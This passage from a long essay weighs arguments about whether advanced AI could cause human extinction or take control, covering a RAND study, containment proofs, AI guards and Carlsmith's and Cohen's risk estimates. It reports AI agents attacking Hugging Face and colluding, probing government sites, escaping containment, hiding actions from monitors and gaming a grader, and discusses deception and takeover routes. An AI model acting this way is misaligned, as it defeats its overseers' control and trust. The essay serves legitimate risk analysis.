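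Laboratory work is also hard in ways that a good plan doesn't remove, as Eric Xing, the computer scientist who heads Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, has stressed. Somebody has to handle the samples, repair the equipment and find out why a procedure that worked last week fails today. Some questions also can't be answered without waiting. Researchers who want to know how a treatment affects people after five years may find an early sign that predicts the answer, but they can't be sure of it until five years have passed.

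Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the need to run experiments would slow a superintelligence down, but they disagree with their critics about how much. Nobody knows whether it would delay the building of microscopic factories by weeks or decades. Kraus expects this obstacle to be greatest for an AI only moderately better than humans, and the first AI to turn against its makers might well be one.

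### A machine that needs people

An AI that killed everyone too soon would also kill the people who keep its computers running. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues make this their central point in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine essay responding to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The researchers, one of whom is a vice president at Google, also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, for example, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the animals that died out were more intelligent than plants.

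They write that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI's energy, chips and network cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive, much as people have reason to keep the plants that make their oxygen. That would change only if machines took over the whole chain of production, including mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories. Robots have improved far more slowly than software, and each step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene.

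This is a good argument against a sudden attack by an AI that exists only in data centres, but a weaker one against losing control. An AI that needed human workers could keep them working by paying, deceiving or threatening them, as human rulers have always done. It could also wait for companies to automate mines and factories for their own reasons. Richards and colleagues consider whether a superintelligence could manipulate people into building what it needs, and recommend training people to resist manipulation, as companies now train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Such training might help against present systems, but it's hard to see why it would be enough against a system more persuasive than any human.

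The Devonian example also weakens their conclusion. It shows that one form of life can wipe out others without intelligence, but also without a fight or any intention to kill, since the plants only grew. Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction to happen in a similar way, as a side effect of an AI using the Earth for something else.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill everyone by known means. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, led the study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with an engineer and a mathematician, and described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

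The three were sceptical of the danger and started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They also ignored disasters that would leave survivors, including the collapse of civilisation.

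They found that nuclear war would probably not be enough. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions couldn't reach everyone, and the fallout couldn't cover all the world's farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did. Billions might die, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild.

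Disease was a more plausible threat. Natural plagues have never come close to killing everyone, but the team thought engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. An AI would have to reach them too, or kill them in some other way.

The third scenario was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not have this effect, since people could move towards the poles. An AI would have to arrange production of the gases on an enormous scale without international monitors stopping it.

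Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that without any one of them it would fail:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep going without human support, because it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed.

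People have used the study to support both sides. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. But a sceptical team examined three methods and could not rule out two of them, which weakened the starting hypothesis. Vermeer wrote that extinction would be "immensely challenging" to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it, and that somebody might create an AI with all four abilities by accident.

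The first item on RAND's list, an aim of causing human extinction, is doubtful. Cohen's imagined agent never has that aim, and extinction is only a side effect of protecting its reward. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think the most likely outcome is an AI that consumes the Earth's resources for some other purpose. Such an AI would need enough industry to transform the planet, which is far more than RAND's second item requires, but it wouldn't need to want anyone dead. The study therefore applies more to deliberate extermination than to the kind of extinction that the best-known pessimists predict.

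### Killing most people and killing everyone

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could be enough for the species to recover eventually. An attack would have to kill at least 99.99994% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, since they would have lived furthest from everyone else or prepared best.

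The survivors' future would depend, though, on whether the AI survived too. They could start again if the attack destroyed the power plants and data centres that the AI depended on. But if the AI kept running, they would have to live in whatever places it left them, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies to the study that once people have permanently lost control, an AI could have billions of years to carry out any plan. An isolated community might survive a pandemic, but it couldn't hide for centuries from an AI that ran everything else. This reply is strong if the AI has already taken control, but it doesn't explain how the AI would do so. For that, the AI would need both control over physical systems and help from humans, which are RAND's second and third requirements.

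Taking control of humanity may require much less killing than causing its extinction. Conquerors have seldom had to kill most of a population; they needed soldiers and officials to obey them. An AI that controlled the electricity supply, communications and food distribution could perhaps demand obedience without killing many people. So although the physical limits RAND found are good evidence that killing everyone would be hard, they are weak evidence that people would stay in charge.

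### Predicting a win without the moves

RAND could only examine methods that people already know about. Pessimists reply that a superintelligence would probably use one that nobody has thought of. To a sceptic, this reply can seem to make their claim impossible to refute, because whenever someone explains why disease or nuclear weapons would fail, the pessimist can say that the AI would find something better.

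Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that AI systems will have alien goals. They say the theory makes no testable predictions about existing systems and can explain friendly behaviour as easily as hostile behaviour. Similarly, someone who suspects that a colleague's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office can explain away the colleague's kindness. The claim that an AI has hidden motives is different from the claim that it would have unknown weapons, but very little evidence could count against an argument that relies on both.

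Defenders of the argument usually answer with a chess analogy. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play. Stuart Russell has made a similar point about chimpanzees, which could not have listed the ways humans might wipe them out and were no safer as a result.

The comparison with Stockfish is a good answer to anyone who says that a danger isn't real unless somebody can describe it. But we can predict that Stockfish will win partly because it has won a vast number of games under the same rules, from a starting position known to be winnable. If either fact changed, the prediction would fail. A superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because the game is a draw if both players avoid mistakes. Even in chess, a much better player can lose if given a large enough handicap.

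The chess comparison can explain why nobody can name the AI's way to win, if people already agree that it has one. It can't prove that a way exists, because it assumes that from the start. Russell's chimpanzee comparison has the same limitation. A chimpanzee might have feared that humans would hunt it with weapons it couldn't imagine, or that they would put out the Sun. It couldn't have explained either fear, but only the first would have been correct.

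Past experience can sometimes support a prediction about what a superintelligence could do, even if nobody can say how it would do it. Security engineers assume that any large program has flaws they haven't found, because large programs nearly always have, so we can reasonably expect a superintelligence to break into many computer systems. People have often fallen for fraud, so we can also reasonably expect it to deceive some of them. There is no comparable record of anyone building microscopic factories in secret or governing a planet against the will of its inhabitants, so a claim that a superintelligence could do those things needs more support.

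Researchers could provide some of it without imagining how a superintelligence thinks. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, recommends choosing a particular technology, stating assumptions about the AI workers available, and estimating how long they would take to build it. It suggests imagining a billion AI systems, each about as good as the best human experts. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence still might, but the two sides would know which extra ability they were arguing about.

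Estimates of this kind have worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian pioneer of spaceflight, calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and that counting the failures might make the method look much worse.

Hardly anyone has tried this for the technologies that matter most here. Epoch AI could think of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers and found that the system could double in size within weeks. If he is right, an AI with a robot workforce could soon do without human power stations, but an AI that had only just turned against its makers would first have to acquire that workforce.

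## Whether humans would notice in time and stop it

People would not have to fight a superintelligence if they noticed a misaligned AI early enough to switch it off, or never built one. Cohen's remark about being outfoxed at every turn applies only once the contest has begun.

### The first attempt that counts

Engineers usually make things safe by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because the most serious error would kill the engineers. They distinguish between Before, when a misaligned AI would lose if it tried to take over, and After, when it would win. People can run as many tests as they like Before, but the methods they choose have to work on the first attempt After, on a system more capable than any they have tested.

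Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with an analogy in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A ruler gives his general one new soldier a day and concludes that such slow growth rules out a coup. But the general's good behaviour while a coup would fail reveals little about what he'll do once it would succeed. Even if the ruler can read the general's mind, catches him wondering whether a coup would work yet, and trains him out of the thought, the ruler still has to hope that the training holds when the army is large enough. The problem is harder with AI because the system itself changes as it becomes more capable.

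How much the ruler can learn from tests depends on how well a disloyal general hides. Suppose the ruler starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the general is disloyal, and the general then passes 300 tests of loyalty. If a disloyal general would never give himself away, the chance is still 10%. But if he would slip up in one test out of 100, he would pass all 300 with a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is disloyal falls to

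(0.1 × 0.049) / (0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%.

Much of the disagreement about the one-attempt argument is about how often a misaligned AI would slip up while it was still too weak to win.

Paul Christiano, who founded the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, agrees with part of the argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. For example, they can study in advance how an AI might learn to look aligned in order to deceive its programmers. They won't notice the other problems unless they solve this one, but after that they can work on the rest by ordinary trial and error.

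Christiano thinks the lack of a second chance makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists. In most fields, a product doesn't sell until its makers have fixed its main faults. Companies can probably sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it's too late.

### Gradual arrival

If AI improves gradually, the last system people test might be only slightly weaker than the first one that could overpower them. Christiano expects developers to keep training AI as it becomes more intelligent, so their methods would never have to carry over from a weak system to a vastly stronger one in a single step. He also expects that before any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker systems would either kill people in more ordinary ways or greatly speed up human research.

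He also doubts that an AI could hide how capable it was, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this training selects against systems that hold back. That is a good reason to expect people to know roughly what an AI can do, but a weaker reason to expect them to know what it wants. An AI that shows its full abilities could still be planning to act against its developers.

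The philosopher William MacAskill's objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* centres on the gradual arrival of superintelligence. In the review that Bensinger quotes, MacAskill argues that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. People would first have to align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to align or control the next one, and so on, so they wouldn't have to align a superintelligence unaided. Vast numbers of AI workers could be doing safety research during this period.

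The steps might come quickly. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI does all the work of AI research, each year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now. He gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration. If progress were five times as fast as now, AI capabilities would advance by five years' worth in the time it took to solve a one-year safety problem, so the plan works only if AI speeds up safety research by a similar amount.

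Bensinger thinks gradual progress would improve our chances about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He points out that in the book's story AI stalls at around human level, so the book's argument doesn't rely on a sudden leap. Even if test scores rise smoothly, nobody can tell from them when an AI will gain a particular dangerous ability. Power can also arrive suddenly when ability grows steadily. For example, if a ruler's army grows by one soldier a day, there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed.

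He also expects little help from AIs that do alignment research. They might be as stumped as we are, obviously fail to make progress, or be confidently wrong. They might also realise that helping isn't in their interest. He thinks an AI smart enough to solve alignment would probably be smart enough to notice that its preferences conflict with human flourishing.

This assumes the two abilities arrive together, which they may not. KataGo was superhuman at Go but missed a danger that amateurs can see, so an AI could perhaps be brilliant at research and have little insight into its own interests. Christiano expects AI to contribute a great deal to alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking a proposal is usually much easier than coming up with it. But people can check a method only on the systems they have, and the most important question here is whether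 it will still work on a system that could defeat them.

MacAskill replied to Bensinger that this doesn't justify near-certainty. Bensinger had said that today's alignment work was insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it would stay insufficient with help from nearly human-level AI and extra time gained by controlling misaligned systems or making deals with them. Clara Collier, another reviewer of the book, argued similarly in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high. But Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that current plans can't work, and she thinks they show only that the plans might fail. The story of the general supports her reading, since it shows that good behaviour can fool a ruler but not that every general is disloyal.

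Even if AI arrives gradually, people might have very little time to respond. Christiano expects AI to take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable, and sees a real chance that this will take only months. He also thinks a catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup that people have little chance to resist. He hasn't ruled out a sudden takeoff either. Bensinger recalls that Christiano put the chance at 30% in 2018, and later said he might raise it to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he then lost. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects AI to improve gradually until it can do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it.

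### Other AI systems as defenders

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, LeCun expects other AI systems to help defend people. He thinks good AI systems will stop bad ones, much as the police stop criminals. Christiano adds that aligned AI could use up opportunities that a misaligned AI would need to grow. For example, if aligned AI has already found and fixed security flaws in the world's computers, a misaligned AI will have fewer ways to break in.

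But Yudkowsky and Soares object that the defenders might not be loyal. Suppose three AI guards watch a fourth system, and each has a 20% chance of failing to report an attempted takeover. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the same training gave all three the same fault, that chance could be as high as 20%. Adding guards therefore helps much less if they share weaknesses, as systems built by similar methods might.

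AI systems used as guards might also cooperate with the system they were guarding. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky puts too much weight on what AI systems would have an incentive to do, because developers can use training to select for systems that compete. They could, for instance, keep searching until they found an AI that raised convincing objections to other systems' proposals. Such checks would fail only if AI systems had an incentive to cooperate and training them to compete didn't work. Christiano also doubts that early systems could establish trust by reading one another's code, because their inner workings would be too messy.

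His answer works best for objections that people can verify. Developers can reward a guard in training for exposing flaws that they recognise once they see them, but they can't easily reward it for exposing flaws that they wouldn't understand. The guard could then become very good at finding ordinary flaws and still keep quiet about a dangerous plan.

Bensinger makes the more practical complaint that good AI systems which reliably stop bad ones appear only in stories about the future. In such a story, another AI would have protected vulnerable people before chatbots could talk anyone into a psychotic episode. In reality, he argues, companies look for a cheap fix only after each problem appears.

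Both sides can now cite real cases. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined in, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. AI systems can therefore cooperate in breaking rules without anyone asking them to. All the agents belonged to one company, however, so the case is weaker evidence of whether a rival company's AI would join them.

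OpenAI has also used AI agents for defence. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that teams of agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI then addressed. One was a flaw in a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the tool's developers had fixed the root cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version at the time. Even if an AI defender finds a weakness quickly, users aren't safe until someone releases the fix and they install it.

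### What the halting problem rules out

Some researchers argue that it is mathematically impossible for any guard, human or machine, to notice and stop every misaligned AI in time. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.

Their proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. The halting problem is to determine whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing showed that no general procedure can give the right answer in every case.

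Now suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. Harm people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops, and the first step harms nobody. So the new program is harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever. Anyone could then find out whether T stops by running the harm checker on the new program. This would work for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

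To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that the state of the world could supply any input. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

The theorem doesn't show that people can't contain a particular system, because it concerns a procedure that would have to work for every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can see that a program will harm nobody if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence might run any program at all. A person with pencil and paper could in principle do that too, but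 people don't run programs at random, and engineers could design an AI not to do so either.

Alfonseca and colleagues also ask for more than safety, because their ideal controller has to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks every program it can't show to be harmless is possible, but it will sometimes block a harmless one. In the same way, an airport could keep out every bomb in an opaque bag by turning away all bags its scanner can't see through, but some innocent passengers would lose their luggage. The theorem therefore means that perfect safety requires giving up some usefulness, and the loss could still be large enough to tempt companies to take risks.

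In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result about alignment, then describe systems to which it doesn't apply. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always stops. In principle, someone could check its output for every possible input, but even a 300-bit input has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

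Melo and colleagues suggest having a second program judge each output of a neural network and replace any it rejects with a harmless one. This safeguard can fail when developers run the network in a loop to make an agent, because the loop might never end. Forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps solves that problem. But somebody still has to write a judge that recognises harm, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

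Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. In an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they noted that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident for all practical purposes that their phones won't start a nuclear war. They thought it wasn't obvious that the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence, and they thought computability theory couldn't settle the question.

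Researchers are still developing this kind of argument. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws on Rice's theorem, which generalizes the result about harm, and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Pessimists don't need these results. Yudkowsky has written that he isn't asking for "provable" alignment, only for good reason to believe that a powerful AI won't kill everyone. Rice's theorem also applies to phone apps, so it gives no reason to think a superintelligence would be harder to control than an app.

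### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, people had to notice and stop real AI systems acting outside their authorised limits. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It later paused some of its training.

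Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported more incidents from the summer. While searching federal government websites, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

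OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, hours after it disclosed those incidents. The Straits Times traces the pause to a different event, in which a research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates that event to 20 September and adds that a kill switch failed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, which it said was 11 days after the pause began. That would mean the pause began on 20 September, the same day as the event.

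These events can be read as reassuring, because people noticed what the agents had done, stopped them and repaired the weaknesses, and civilisation was never in danger. OpenAI was willing to interrupt its most important work. Its response also seems to have become much faster, coming nine days after the July attack began but on the same day in September. OpenAI's agents later tested the strengthened defences and, according to OpenAI, found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

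On the alarming reading, people kept finding problems late and then fixed only the ones they had found. OpenAI had already paused and tightened its controls once before the September escape. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

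The known incidents may also make AI look easier to catch than it is, because nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. These agents weren't obviously trying to escape human control, though. METR thought the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the agents' evaluation was scored. A system planning a takeover would have more reason to hide, but its discovery would also give people more reason to act quickly.

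The incidents count against the idea that the first sign of trouble would be a successful takeover. AI systems far too weak to defeat humanity have misbehaved in ways that people could detect and study, as Christiano expected. But the response also resembles Bensinger's prediction that developers would patch each problem and carry on until the next one, and OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

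### Who would press pause

A warning helps only if people are willing to stop building the AI. In 2019, Christiano was 50-50 on whether humanity would handle a new problem with very high stakes well, and the response to COVID made him less confident. He thinks getting everyone to refrain from building powerful AI would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the danger was clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

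Some AI companies have asked for such coordination. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that the essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. That month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

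MacAskill wants people to have the option of slowing AI down, but he objects to the immediate global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. He thinks a ban is extremely unlikely and could backfire by giving companies that are behind time to catch up, so that more of them would be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. Bensinger answers that calling a policy unlikely can be self-fulfilling, and that many ideas that look politically hopeless suddenly become viable.

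OpenAI's September pause is weak evidence about whether a company would stop for long. It lasted less than two weeks, and the company could end it by repairing its security. If the problem were an AI's goals rather than a gap in its restrictions, perhaps nobody would know how to fix it or how long that would take. The company would then have to stay paused while its competitors kept going, or persuade them to stop too.

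## How individual experts arrive at a probability

The probability that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on several questions, including whether companies would stop in time. Most people who state a p(doom) make a single overall judgement rather than answering each question separately. Joseph Carlsmith and Michael Cohen wrote out their calculations, and got about 5% and at least 39% respectively.

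### Multiplying six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The estimate concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, make plans, and understand how power would help them. Carlsmith divided it into steps and gave each one a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

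| By 2070 | Probability | Carlsmith's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Narrower systems may do the work just as well |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
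| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may respond to smaller incidents first |
| Such systems permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | People may still contain them |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith thought that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, would still be far short of the end of human control. He gave people a 60% chance of stopping AI systems that had already done that much harm.

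He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, but the note announcing the change has no new figures for the separate steps. Someone who now takes for granted that people can and will build such systems would get 9.9% from the rest of his original figures.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". His overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end figures for each step. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

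### Adding up the ways to survive

Cohen did his calculation for an essay prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. He took its question to be how likely AI is ever to cause an existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrives by 2070. He listed the ways in which humanity could survive the arrival of AI capable of taking over the world:

1. Every country where a developer might want to work bans the dangerous kinds of AI, and governments enforce the bans (20%).
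2. One group or a small alliance stops everyone else, using ordinary weapons, spyware or AI that isn't yet dangerous (15%).
3. A group does the same with AI that could take over the world but is built not to (13%).
4. Nobody stops developers, but fewer than ten ever run such AI carelessly (3%).
5. Many developers run it, but at least one of the six assumptions behind Cohen's argument about reward fails for every agent they build (10%).

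These add up to 61%, which leaves at least 39% for catastrophe. Cohen set each figure higher than he believed so that an optimist would have less to dispute. Adding them also favors the optimist, because it assumes that no two routes would both work. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 48%, and the chance of catastrophe about 52%.

He was much less generous about what would happen if all five routes failed. He assigned no probability to people defeating such an AI after it turned on them, or to an AI taking over and letting them live. He gave only a 5% chance that his assumption about being outfoxed would fail for even 1% of these agents, but he had already defined them as capable of taking over the world. Whether greater intelligence would defeat humanity is therefore hardly part of his calculation.

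Cohen suggested that anyone who thinks AI will never become that capable should raise the 3% he gave the fourth route. Raising it to 40% would cut the chance of catastrophe to 2%. A reader persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor's account of power might well raise it that far.

### What happens to everything left out

Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and includes the chance that powerful AI doesn't arrive, while Cohen takes human-level AI for granted and sets no end date. If Carlsmith assumed that powerful AI will arrive, instead of giving it a 65% chance, his result would rise only to 7.9%. Removing the 2070 deadline would raise it further, but most of the remaining gap between the two estimates probably comes from how each man treats futures he didn't describe. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six steps to catastrophe and counts any departure from them as survival, whereas Cohen adds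 up the chances of the ways to survive that he lists and assumes that humanity otherwise dies.

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls Carlsmith's approach conjunctive, because all its conditions must hold for the catastrophe to happen. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, prefers to think of the risk as disjunctive.

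Soares objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that multiplying many probabilities together pushes the result towards zero. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method of multiplying steps.

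The mistake is to treat linked events as independent. Soares's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. If a candidate unexpectedly survives the first few stages, whatever helped him will probably help him in the rest, so his chances in the later stages should be much higher than they seemed at the start. Similarly, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, people are probably bad at stopping them.

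Carlsmith accepted some of this, and had been thinking of raising his 40% for permanent disempowerment. But he replied that some claims require several separate things to happen, and that it is then right to multiply the probabilities of those things. He thought the argument about AI needed at least three steps: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail. His three-step version gave 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 4.6%. This is only a weak check on his longer version, because he chose the figures to agree with it.

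Soares's own estimates show the effect he warned about. He got 77% with three steps and 69% with Carlsmith's six, to which he assigned probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. He considered both results too low.

Soares suggested also writing the chance of survival as a product of probabilities. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. His illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. That is true, but Soares had made the same complaint about the six steps to catastrophe.

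Someone who accepted both products would assign 5% to one story of catastrophe and 22.5% to one story of survival, leaving 72.5% for futures that fit neither. Their overall estimate of the risk would depend far more on how they divided that remainder than on either product. Soares is therefore right that the layout lowers Carlsmith's answer, but that doesn't make 77% any better supported.

### Would advanced AI be misaligned at all?

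Carlsmith gave 40% to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. Soares gave it 90%, and the optimists would go far below 40%. Changing only this figure to 90% raises Carlsmith's overall estimate to 11.6%, and changing it to 5% lowers the estimate to 0.6%. People also disagree sharply about whether humans could contain a hostile AI, but that question matters much less if advanced AI wants roughly what its makers intended.

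Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They argue that developers have far more control over an AI than parents or governments have over a person, because developers can inspect and change every connection in the AI's network. Training makes vast numbers of these changes, each in the direction that improves performance. A secret plan to harm people would take up part of the network that could be doing something useful, so they think training would tend to dismantle it.

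Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was much more pessimistic. He answered that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of other thoughts don't necessarily overwrite it. If future AI learns more like a brain, the argument about training may not apply. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Belrose denied that her case depended on future AI resembling a language model. She thought it would hold for almost any system that developers align by adjusting its insides directly rather than by rewarding and punishing it from outside.

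Developers can change every connection in an AI without knowing which ones to change, just as someone can edit every letter of a book in a language they can't read. Carlsmith worries mainly that machine learning searches for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, while developers neither choose nor understand the objectives behind that behaviour. Training can remove a hidden plan that lowers the score, but a plan may barely lower the score of an AI that behaves well because it expects to be tested.

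Carlsmith also saw limits to this danger, because an AI that pretends to be aligned has to care about what happens after its release, expect to gain enough from it, and avoid detection by people looking for such behaviour. He found it plausible that strong training against any visible power-seeking would be enough, at least for systems that people also monitor and restrict.

Pope has also argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. His essay on this won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. People who expect a sharp left turn often point to how quickly humans outgrew the goals that evolution had shaped. Pope argues that this happened because people began passing on what they had learned, so knowledge built up within a few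 generations while evolution remained slow. He argues that AI training has no similar gap to close, because developers already train each system on a large part of what humans have written.

If Pope is right, methods that work on one generation of AI are more likely to work on the next. One commenter on Byrnes's essay called this the main crux and said Belrose and Pope needed a better reason to trust step-by-step improvement than a feeling that it should work.

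Since that debate, AI systems have misbehaved in more telling ways. For example, o3 broke promises in order to please its grader, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. These cases make it harder to believe that an AI simply does what its developers meant to train it to do, but neither shows anything like a lasting desire to rule people.

How far such events should move an estimate depends on how surprising they would be if alignment were easy. Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's 40% and thinks the events are twice as likely if alignment is hard. By Bayes' rule, the 40% rises to

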